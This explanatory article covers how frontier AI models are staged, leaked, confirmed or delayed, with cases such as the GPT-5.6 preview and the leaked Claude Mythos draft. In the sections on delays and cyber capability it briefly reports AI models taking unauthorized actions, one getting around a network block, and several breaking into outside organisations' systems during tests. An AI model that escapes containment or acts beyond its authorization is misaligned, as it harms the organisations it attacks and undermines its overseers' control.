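# Leaks, staged releases and security delays: what AI developers say about unreleased frontier models

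## What are a staged release, an unconfirmed leak and a security delay?

AI developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, or release them first to a few chosen users, and cite security as the reason. On 25 June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would at first give its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, an article relaying the story, appeared before either OpenAI or the White House had commented publicly. OpenAI confirmed the story on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

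GPT-5.6 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Until OpenAI spoke, the news about it was an unconfirmed leak, meaning information about an unreleased model that has become public without the developer having said whether it is true. OpenAI then began a staged release, in which a developer gives access to a model in steps, by size, user group or function. For everyone outside the chosen group, this was also a security delay, a postponement or restriction that the developer explains by the risk of misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. Because this definition depends on the developer's explanation, it would still apply if a company ran short of computing power and blamed security.

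### From internal use to general availability

A model is first used internally, when only the developer's staff can run it. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months at this stage while the companies test and refine them, according to AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The commentary adds that companies have a commercial motive to keep models internal, because a system that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors lack it. Even at this stage, a model can have access to outside systems. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

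Early access, which OpenAI calls alpha, lets some users try a model before its launch. In a limited preview, only users chosen by the developer or cleared by a government can use the model. Taking part in the alpha for GPT-5.6 did not guarantee users a place in the limited preview that followed.

OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a help page named after the three sizes of the model, limited that preview to selected organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative. There was no application form or waiting list, and a paid ChatGPT subscription did not give access. Participants could use the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or through the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, but approval for one did not include the other. They could use it for ordinary work under safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use,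 such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes block legitimate requests, and said the preview was partly meant to find out how often.

Trusted access runs alongside these steps. It is a standing programme that gives vetted users, such as security teams, capabilities that the public version refuses. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May it had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a publicly known software flaw:

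- The default GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit (code that makes use of the flaw to attack a system) and offers a scanner or detection rules instead.
- GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit, together with a vulnerable test server to try it on, but will not run it against a live target.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, runs it.

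OpenAI chose these examples, so they show the intended behaviour but are weak evidence of how reliably the model keeps to it. They do show what changes from level to level. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Membership of the programme did not include access to the GPT-5.6 preview, so a security firm could have trusted access to one model and no access to the next.

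At general availability, any customer can use the model. GPT-5.6 reached this stage on 9 July, when Axios published *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). However, a developer can still limit access to the best models in a family it has released. OpenAI later stated on its help page that people on the Free and Go plans get Luna, the cheapest of the three sizes, but not Sol, the strongest.

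### Access through servers, and published weights

All of these steps depend on the model staying on machines the developer controls, either its own or a cloud provider's. Users send text in and receive text back, while the developer keeps the model's weights, the large set of numbers produced by training. This also lets the developer close an account, slow down a suspicious user or switch the model off for everybody. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to switch off two models it had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from them, and Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* reports that it disabled all access to both.

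A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. Anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them, run them on suitable hardware and remove the content filters. Personal computers cannot run the largest models, but the need for more powerful hardware would not stop a company or a state.

The older literature treated this difference as a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems from 2018 to 2022 and distinguished six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and documentation also published. More open release makes outside auditing easier and control harder. Her example of staged release was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. She found that developers closed or limited their language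 models more often after GPT-2.

The meaning of "staged release" has changed since then. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing successively larger sets of weights, none of which it could take back. The stages of GPT-5.6 differed in who could use the model. Solaiman would class all of them as hosted or API access, and OpenAI could have reversed any of them.

### Leaks of information, of access and of weights

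The distinction between servers and weights also decides how serious a leak is. The word covers three different events.

A leak of information reveals to outsiders that a model exists, what it can do or how the company plans to release it. The memo behind the GPT-5.6 story is a mild case. In a more damaging case in 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. The developer cannot take back leaked information, but the leak does not let anyone use a model.

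In a leak of access, people whom the developer has not approved can use the model but do not obtain its weights. This happened to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026 for selected partners only. Members of a private online forum gained access at about the time of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A developer can end such access once it has found the route, but by the same account the group was still using Mythos about two weeks after gaining access. A single leak can also expose many models, as when a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal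 models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025.

A developer cannot undo a leak of a model's weights. Stability AI, a British company, planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 in two steps, first as a hosted service and then as downloadable weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the staged release. The company had planned to publish the weights anyway, so the leak only made them public earlier. If a developer never intended to publish a model's weights, a leak would mean it could no longer decide who may use the model.

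### What state a report is in

News about an unreleased model can be unconfirmed, partly confirmed, confirmed, corrected or denied, depending on what the developer has said about it. This status is separate from how good the evidence is. On 25 June, for example, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited its own source for the government's request and named the two White House offices that had made it. This made the story more credible, but it remained unconfirmed.

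Partial confirmation is common and easy to misread. After the report about Mythos, Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic thus confirmed the investigation and described the limit of the damage as known that day, but did not confirm that the group had gained access.

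In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies thought some internal models were too dangerous ever to release. OpenAI confirmed that its safety requirements could slow launches, and Anthropic confirmed that it had postponed a stage of training, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026). Neither company announced that it would withhold a whole generation of models from release.

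A developer may confirm a report without confirming every detail in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in his memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In a public post, OpenAI confirmed the request and the preview, but on this point it said only that it had shared the participants' identities with the government. Sharing identities doesn't necessarily involve waiting for approval, so the source for that detail is still the memo.

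A report counts as corrected when the developer or the outlet replaces a wrong detail and leaves the rest unchanged, and as denied when the developer says the central claim is false. If the developer stays silent or says "no comment", the report counts as neither corrected nor denied.

### Four things the press calls a delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay announcing a six-week delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* described this as a delay of six weeks or more before the company would train its newest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as six weeks before the public would get the model. In the passages CyberScoop quotes, Amodei adds to the confusion by mentioning a pause in the general release of new models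 and, separately, a limit on the use of one model inside the company. Anthropic's earlier statement about postponing a stage of training fits KTVU's version but doesn't settle what the six weeks refer to.

Much of this confusion would go away if reports kept four events apart.

**Slower training** means that the developer stops or slows work on an unfinished model. Customers notice nothing at first. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, it told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network block on 20 September.

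A **later release** means that the model exists but reaches the public later than planned or never. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg described the earlier release as scrapped rather than delayed in its headline, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

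**Narrower access** means that the launch goes ahead, but for fewer people, as with GPT-5.6. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* described the company as delaying a full public launch. That is accurate for most customers, but a small group of partners got the model that same day.

**Withdrawal after release** means that people who already had the model lose it, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June, Fortune (2026) grouped that case with the GPT-5.6 preview as two frontier models kept from general release within a month. But the withdrawal forced customers to stop work that was under way, while the GPT-5.6 preview made them wait for access.

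### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a threshold for cyber capability called Critical. Before the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested the model on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it was below Critical. OpenAI still staged the release, reasoning that such tests cannot capture every way in which people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A developer can therefore delay a model's public release even when the model is below the threshold. Developers also set these thresholds themselves and can change them. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it described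 the new guidelines as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" in a statement carried by the US television station KQ2.

### System cards

A system card is the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It is usually the most detailed document outsiders get, and it should give the evidence for claims such as "below Critical". Timing limits its use in these cases. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it referred readers to a preview system card and promised fuller results for the general release. On the day when the restricted release was only a rumour, the public had no card to check it against. A card is also the company's own account, and readers without access to the model cannot repeat the tests in it.

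### Why the reason is usually cyber capability

In 2026, developers and officials attributed most of these restrictions to what the models could do in computer security. Someone repairing a flaw and someone attacking through it both have to find it first, and both may want a working exploit, so a filter that looks only at the request often cannot tell them apart. Restricting access lets developers control who can use the model. A delay of a few weeks can also give defenders a head start, which is the time they have with a capability before attackers get an equal one. Software companies can use that time to repair flaws before attackers find them.

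Washington stepped in over GPT-5.6 for the same reason. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own figures support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, the company rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview, and Sol used about a third as much output.

From July onwards, the same capability caused a different worry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. The problem was the models' own conduct, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI cited this kind of concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Vetting users does little against that risk, because a model can exceed its instructions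 when working for a vetted customer, or for the developer's own staff before any release.

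## How do unreleased models become known, and what do developers answer?

The plan to restrict GPT-5.6 became public because people at OpenAI talked to a reporter. Other unreleased models have become known through a badly configured website, a line of code, an anonymous entry on a testing site or a customer's employee. How a model became known matters when judging a report, because evidence that proves a model exists may not show who made it, what it can do or when it will be released.

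### The channels

Companies draft their announcements in publishing software ahead of time, and one wrong setting can make the drafts public. Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaked this way in March 2026. A leaked draft is good evidence that the model exists and of how the company meant to describe it. It is weaker evidence of the release plan, because the company may have changed its mind or written several versions. Its performance claims are no better supported than those in a finished announcement.

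The names of unreleased models can turn up in public code. In late February 2026, a proposed change to OpenAI's public Codex repository, for handling images at full resolution, carried the condition "GPT-5.4 or newer". OpenAI's latest coding model at the time was GPT-5.3-Codex. Hours later the condition read "gpt-5.3-codex or newer" (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* (Noles, 2026) lists further traces: a second proposed change that mentioned a "Fast mode" for GPT-5.4, a screenshot of the model menu that an OpenAI employee posted and then deleted, and an error message Noles received on 2 March, which contained a long internal name beginning "gpt-5.4". OpenAI released the model on 5 March, the date on its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

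These traces proved little more than that OpenAI's staff were preparing software for a model of that name. Noles guessed that the parts of the internal name referred to a test group, a hardware cluster and an experiment number. He also thought Codex had become faster and more thorough, but admitted that this could be a placebo effect. Some people claimed that GPT-5.4 would handle two million tokens (units of text) at once, but OpenAI's code did not support that claim, according to Dataconomy (2026). The traces were also a poor guide to timing. The same article, dated the day of the release, reported prediction-market odds of only 55% for a launch by April.

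Developers also test unfinished models in public under invented names, to get feedback from people who don't know whose model they are using. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that in early March users of Arena, a site where people compare the answers of unnamed models, suspected that an entry called "Galapagos" was GPT-5.4. Anyone can try such a model, so outsiders get better evidence of its ability than they would from a draft or a line of code, but poor evidence of who made it.

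On 11 March, the same month, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to dozens of models. Many developers wrongly took it for V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Baptista (2026) set out the evidence in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. The chatbot described itself as Chinese and gave the same training cut-off as DeepSeek's chatbot, May 2025. It had roughly the size and memory that Chinese media expected of V4. One engineer thought its style of reasoning was the strongest sign, because it is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed that the model was V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems.

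Ozkul was right. On 18 March, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was its model (Baptista, 2026, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*). The head of Xiaomi's model team had worked at DeepSeek, which may explain some of the resemblance.

Staff who talk to reporters can reveal the company's reasons, which code and test entries don't show. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information about a question-and-answer session on 24 June 2026 at which Altman informed OpenAI's employees of the limited preview. One of them added that Altman thought the preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. Because both people heard the same talk, they can confirm what Altman said but are not independent evidence that it was true.

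Partners who receive a model early can leak the model itself. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, and a post on the anonymous forum 4chan linked to it the same day. People could then download the model and test it themselves. According to VentureBeat, they found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

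Its origin was less clear. The model used the same request format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". (Quantising a model means storing its numbers with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.) Others suspected that Mistral was leaking a new model on purpose. Nobody could tell from the files alone whether the model was new, or whether the company, an employee or a customer had leaked it.

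Officials hear about unreleased models when developers brief them. Axios reported that in April 2026 OpenAI briefed federal agencies, state governments and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on a cybersecurity product within about a week. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. Each briefing increases the number of people who could talk. An official can say with authority what a government asked for, but may know a model's abilities only from the developer's presentation. Readers often cannot tell whether a source is an official. The source who named the two White House offices behind the GPT-5.6 request also told Axios that OpenAI had been "proactively working with the administration", which someone at OpenAI or in the administration could have said.

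### What developers answer

Developers can avoid committing themselves by not replying. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about Hunter Alpha, which turned out to be Xiaomi's model. Xiaomi kept quiet for a week and benefited from the mystery. Hunter Alpha had processed 160 billion tokens by 15 March and, by Xiaomi's count, more than a trillion by the time the company came forward. The model's profile page warned that the provider logged everything users typed and might train on it.

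"No comment" differs from silence only in acknowledging the question. It commits the company to nothing, as long as the speaker's manner doesn't give away the answer. The OpenAI employee who had posted the GPT-5.4 screenshot jokingly told Noles, "You saw nothing." This was formally a refusal, but it was close to a confirmation because the employee had just deleted the screenshot. A company can also withhold a single detail while confirming the rest, as OpenAI did when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview without naming the partners.

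Some developers confirm only that a model exists and is theirs. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI took five days to confirm that Pony Alpha, another anonymous entry on OpenRouter, belonged to its GLM-5 system. Such a confirmation makes the developer responsible for whatever users have already found in the model, including faults. Xiaomi reduced that responsibility a little by calling Hunter Alpha an "early internal test build" of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

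More often, the company confirms the report and gives its own explanation. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI called the restriction of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" towards "broader availability in the coming weeks", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. This committed OpenAI to a rough date, which it met 13 days later. OpenAI also publicly objected to the arrangement becoming permanent, so anyone can hold the company to that position if it accepts similar terms again.

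Mistral confirmed the miqu leak but rejected two popular theories, that the model was new and that Mistral had planted it. In a post on 31 January 2024, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), chief executive Arthur Mensch wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

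Mensch also acknowledged that a customer had lost control of Mistral's files and that an early Mistral model was built on Meta's work. These admissions were all the more awkward because miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the early tests described by The Decoder. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, which people had already copied, but commented there that the poster "might consider attribution".

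Companies often deny less than they seem to, so their denials need closer reading than any other answer. In October 2024 the technology site The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model code-named Orion by December. Two hours later Altman replied on X, "fake news out of control". Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO calls GPT-5 Orion report ‘fake news out of control’*, a copy of a VentureBeat article, pointed out that he had not called the story false or identified a mistake in it. Altman also called the report "random fantasy", according to The Decoder (2024).

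A spokesperson then made a narrower statement, which the fact-checking site Fact Crescendo quotes: "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year." This addressed only the timing of a release, so it was compatible with Orion being real, and even with OpenAI having dropped a December launch the day before. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, but "fake news" was a poor description of a story that was right about the model and may have been right about the plan. Fact Crescendo nevertheless took Altman's post to mean that the claims about Orion were false.

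OpenAI was blunter about a fake leak in February 2026. A new Reddit account claimed that the company had shelved a Super Bowl advertisement for an orb-shaped device with earbuds, and the hoaxers supported the claim with a fake website and footage of a well-known actor. OpenAI's spokesperson called it "totally fake", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Denounces Viral 'Leaked' Super Bowl Device Ad as Fake*. But this denial covered only the advertisement, not whether OpenAI was working on such a device.

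Finally, a company can hint at a model before releasing it. On 3 March 2026, about an hour after announcing a smaller update, OpenAI posted on X, "5.4 sooner than you Think." The capital T was probably a pun on GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model it released two days later. The post confirmed the name and promised an early release without giving a date. OpenAI did not say what the model could do, so it had no claim to live up to, and developers speculated, as eWeek's *OpenAI Teases GPT-5.4 with Cryptic Post* (2026) reported. Days earlier, someone had removed the same name from OpenAI's public code. OpenAI evidently did not mind people knowing the name, so it most likely wanted to choose when they learned it.

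Hints also make later denials harder to believe. Four days before Altman attacked the Orion story, he asked on X what to give ChatGPT for its second birthday that November. TechRadar's *Sam Altman slams ChatGPT-5 model rumor as ‘fake news’* (2024) set the two posts side by side and noted his history of announcing products cryptically.

### The Axios correction of April 2026

Reporters make mistakes too, and a correction may not reach the people who read the first version. On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, Axios published Sabin's *OpenAI plans staggered rollout of new model over cybersecurity risk*. Citing one source, Sabin wrote that OpenAI was finalising "a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities" and, like Anthropic, would release it only to a small set of companies. A reprint on the site ThreatBeat preserves this original opening.

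Axios later rewrote the headline and the first sentence. The corrected version, *Scoop*, says that OpenAI is finalising "a product" for a small set of partners. An editor's note says that this product is separate from OpenAI's new model, and that OpenAI is not staggering the model's release to select companies. The story adds that the product is different from OpenAI's next general model, code-named "Spud", and that OpenAI's plans for releasing Spud are unclear. Axios did not say who noticed the error or how it arose, and the story contains no comment from OpenAI.

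The correction changed one noun but substantially altered the account. According to the first version, the two best-known American developers had both decided within a week that their next models were too dangerous for general release. In the corrected version, only Anthropic had decided this, while OpenAI was preparing a special tool for security teams.

By then other outlets had repeated Axios's original report. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* described a new OpenAI model for a small group of companies. The Decoder then rewrote the article as *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies*, explained what Axios had first reported and marked the update at the top.

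Others changed only part of the story or none of it:

- Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) kept the wrong claim in its headline, above a summary that correctly described a cybersecurity product. Many of the 37 comments took the headline's version for granted. In one of the first, a reader mocked OpenAI for having "the exact same thing" as Anthropic.
- DigitalToday, a Korean outlet, still had the "new model" in its English version in May.
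- The ThreatBeat reprint still had the old headline and wording in July, with a link to Axios for anyone who wanted to read more.
- Inshorts' *OpenAI plans phased rollout of new AI model over cybersecurity*, an Indian news summary, told its readers that the model would not get a wide release.
- gentic.news' *OpenAI's 'Mythos' Model for Cybersecurity to Get Limited, Staggered Release* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, went further and gave OpenAI's model the name of Anthropic's.

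The corrected wording was also imperfect. The product OpenAI announced on 14 April was a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI described as "a variant of GPT‑5.4 trained to be cyber-permissive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer who follows these releases closely, called it "a new model" and found the announcement hard to follow. The first version was therefore right that a restricted OpenAI model was coming, but wrong about which one. OpenAI released Spud separately on 23 April, as GPT-5.5.

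The comparison with Mythos was also weaker than the original suggested. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI planned to extend its vetted programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). However, GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

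### Why "no comment" can reveal less than a denial

A developer that denies false rumours and declines to discuss true ones can reveal which are true, because outsiders can learn the pattern. Suppose it faces ten rumours in a year, and outsiders know that five are true but not which five. If it says "no comment" to all ten, outsiders still give each rumour a 50% chance of being true. If it denies the five false ones, outsiders who know the pattern can infer that the other five are true, even though the developer never confirmed them.

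Denying only some of the false rumours leaks less, but it still leaks:

| False rumours denied | "No comment" answers | Share of those rumours that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 8 | 63% |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 83% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 100% |

If a share *p* of rumours is true, and the company denies a share *d* of the false ones and answers "no comment" to all other rumours, the chance that a rumour is true after a "no comment" is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). Outsiders therefore learn something from a "no comment" unless *d* is zero.

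A company that stays silent about every rumour leaves the false ones uncorrected. In March 2026, DeepSeek let people believe for days that Hunter Alpha was its model. That rumour was flattering, though, and a false report of a dangerous model or a failed training run would be harder to ignore. A company could also deny true reports so that its responses don't reveal which ones are true, but each launch would then expose an earlier lie, and people would soon stop believing its denials. A company about to sell shares to the public would also face legal risk.

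A leaked document removes most of the doubt that a "no comment" is meant to protect. Suppose one of the rumours above has a 50% chance of being true, and a detailed draft announcement then appears. If such a draft is 19 times as likely to appear when the rumour is true as when it is false, the odds that the rumour is true rise from 1:1 to 19:1, or 95%.

In an example with invented values, each percentage point of remaining doubt is worth one unit to the company, and getting its own explanation into the first news stories is worth 20. Before the draft appears, silence protects 50 units and speaking gains 20, so the company should stay silent. Afterwards, silence protects only 5 units and speaking still gains 20, so the company should speak. Silence may also do further harm, since reporters will quote the draft as the company's position, including any passages the company had meant to change.

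This suggests a rule that would let a developer speak without giving away its other secrets. It could answer truthfully whenever detailed documents or files appear, whether genuine or forged, and say "no comment" to everything else. Outsiders can already see whether there is a document, so they would learn nothing about other rumours from the company's decision to answer. Mistral's confirmation of miqu would fit the rule, and so would OpenAI's denial of the Super Bowl advertisement. Altman's attack on the Orion story would not, because The Verge had sources but had published no document. That attack gives outsiders some reason to treat OpenAI's silence about a later rumour as a sign that the rumour is true.

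## How did Anthropic respond when its Mythos announcement leaked?

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that a draft announcement of its next model was publicly accessible online. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model. The short confirmation did not name the model or mention the danger of cyberattacks, a main subject of the draft. Anthropic published the full announcement of Claude Mythos Preview twelve days later, on 7 April. Outsiders can therefore compare the leaked draft, the confirmation and the final announcement.

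### How the draft came out

Anthropic ran its website on an off-the-shelf content management system, software that stores and publishes a site's text and images. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explained that every file staff uploaded to the system's central store was public unless somebody marked it as private, and that downloading a file required no login. Drafts had no link on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the store could find and read them.

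Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately located and reviewed the documents. Pauwels put the number of unpublished files at close to 3,000. It isn't clear who found the store first. Techzine credits both men with the discovery, while Nolan wrote that Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the material.

Many of the files were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. A few were private, including an image with a title about an employee's parental leave and a PDF describing an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at a manor in the English countryside, where guests would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. The draft announcement was laid out as a finished web page, with headings and a publication date.

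After hearing from Fortune, Anthropic stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it. Fortune published two articles late that evening, and the main one, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), included the company's reply. A spokesperson blamed "human error" in configuring the system and described the files as early drafts of content that Anthropic had considered publishing. The spokesperson also said the leak did not involve customer data, AI systems, core infrastructure or security architecture, and that Anthropic's own AI tools had not caused it.

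Copies of the drafts remained after the store was closed, and by the next day what appeared to be the full drafts were circulating online, according to an update to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The Decoder used the word "allegedly" but found that the text matched Fortune's reporting.

### The draft, the statement and the announcement

The table compares the draft, as Fortune and The Decoder described it, with the spokesperson's statement and with the two main documents of 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *System Card* (2026). Prices are per million tokens, first for the text a customer sends and then for the text the model produces.

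| | Leaked draft | Statement, 26 March | Announcement and system card, 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Claude Mythos in one version, Claude Capybara in another | None given | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Capability | "By far the most powerful" model Anthropic had developed, with much higher scores than Claude Opus 4.6 | "A step change", with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity | Better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws |
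| Cyber risk | Unprecedented; the first of a wave of models that could outpace defenders | No risk described; a "deliberate" release because of the model's strength | Possibly severe harm to economies, public safety and national security if such abilities spread |
| Cost of serving | "Very expensive" for Anthropic and for customers | Not mentioned | Customer prices of $25 and $125 |
| Who gets access | A small group of organisations, to strengthen their own code | "A small group of early access customers" | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations, for cybersecurity only |
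| When others will | Gradually; no general release until the model was much more efficient | Not mentioned | No general release planned for this model; similar models later, with new safeguards |

Everything the spokesperson said about the model agrees with the later documents. The largest omission was the hacking risk. The spokesperson listed cybersecurity last of three areas in which the model had improved, and indicated that Anthropic was being careful without explaining what it was worried about.

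In the statement, Anthropic also described testing with selected customers as standard practice in the industry. Early access is standard in general, but Anthropic was planning a less ordinary release. In the system card, it called its release decision "novel in a number of ways" and noted that it had never before published such a card for a model it was not making generally available. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, likewise described the April programme as a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

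The draft differs most from the announcement on the cost of running the model. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". In March, then, it saw two obstacles to a general release, the expense and the hacking risk. In the April announcement, it gave customer prices but tied wider access only to better safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cyber capabilities, which allows for other reasons, but it named none in the introduction.

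Customers who read only the April documents would not have known that Mythos would probably have stayed scarce for a while even if it had been harmless. The security reason could still be true, since the draft gave both reasons, and a company may drop a true but unexciting point while editing.

Anthropic also took a stricter position on general release. According to the draft, access through the API would expand gradually. In April the company ruled out general availability for Mythos Preview and spoke of releasing other models of its class. The change may have resulted from further testing, work on the safeguards, or the attention that followed the leak, but the documents do not show which.

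Details in the leaked files support Anthropic's description of them as early drafts. The Capybara version changed the name in the title and body but left "Claude Mythos" in the subtitle. Both versions explained that the name evoked the "connective tissue" between ideas, which does not fit a model named after a rodent. By April, Anthropic had a new explanation, based on the Greek word for a narrative.

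Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it had rewritten in February, did not require the restriction on Mythos. This is explained in a footnote in the system card but appears in none of the March texts. The card's summary of risks under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and rates the catastrophic risk from these as low. Cyber capabilities have a separate chapter. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone.

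### Did the plan to begin with defenders predate the leak?

Anthropic wrote its plan for handling the model's cyber risks before it knew that Fortune had the draft announcement, which is evidence that it didn't invent the plan in response to the leak. The draft said that the company would release the model early to organisations to give them a "head start" in making their code more robust. It also said that Anthropic intended to share what it learned about the model's near-term cyber risks so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic wrote the draft for eventual publication, so it is better evidence of the plan than of the motives behind it.

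The dates in the April documents also suggest that Anthropic had begun giving people access to Mythos before the leak. Its staff could use an early version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. By 7 April, according to the announcement, many partners had been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks". The leak had happened only twelve days earlier, so some of them must have started before it. The spokesperson had also mentioned early-access customers on 26 March.

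Anthropic may still have added to the plan after the leak. Neither Fortune nor The Decoder found the name Project Glasswing in the draft, the large sums that came with it, or the decision not to sell Mythos Preview generally. The leak could also have changed the date of the announcement. Fortune mentioned that the draft had a publication date but did not print the date, which would show whether Anthropic brought the launch forward.

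### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing so that the owners of important software would have a head start in finding and repairing flaws. It expected capabilities like those of Mythos to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic named the project after a butterfly with transparent wings, which hides in plain sight much as software flaws do.

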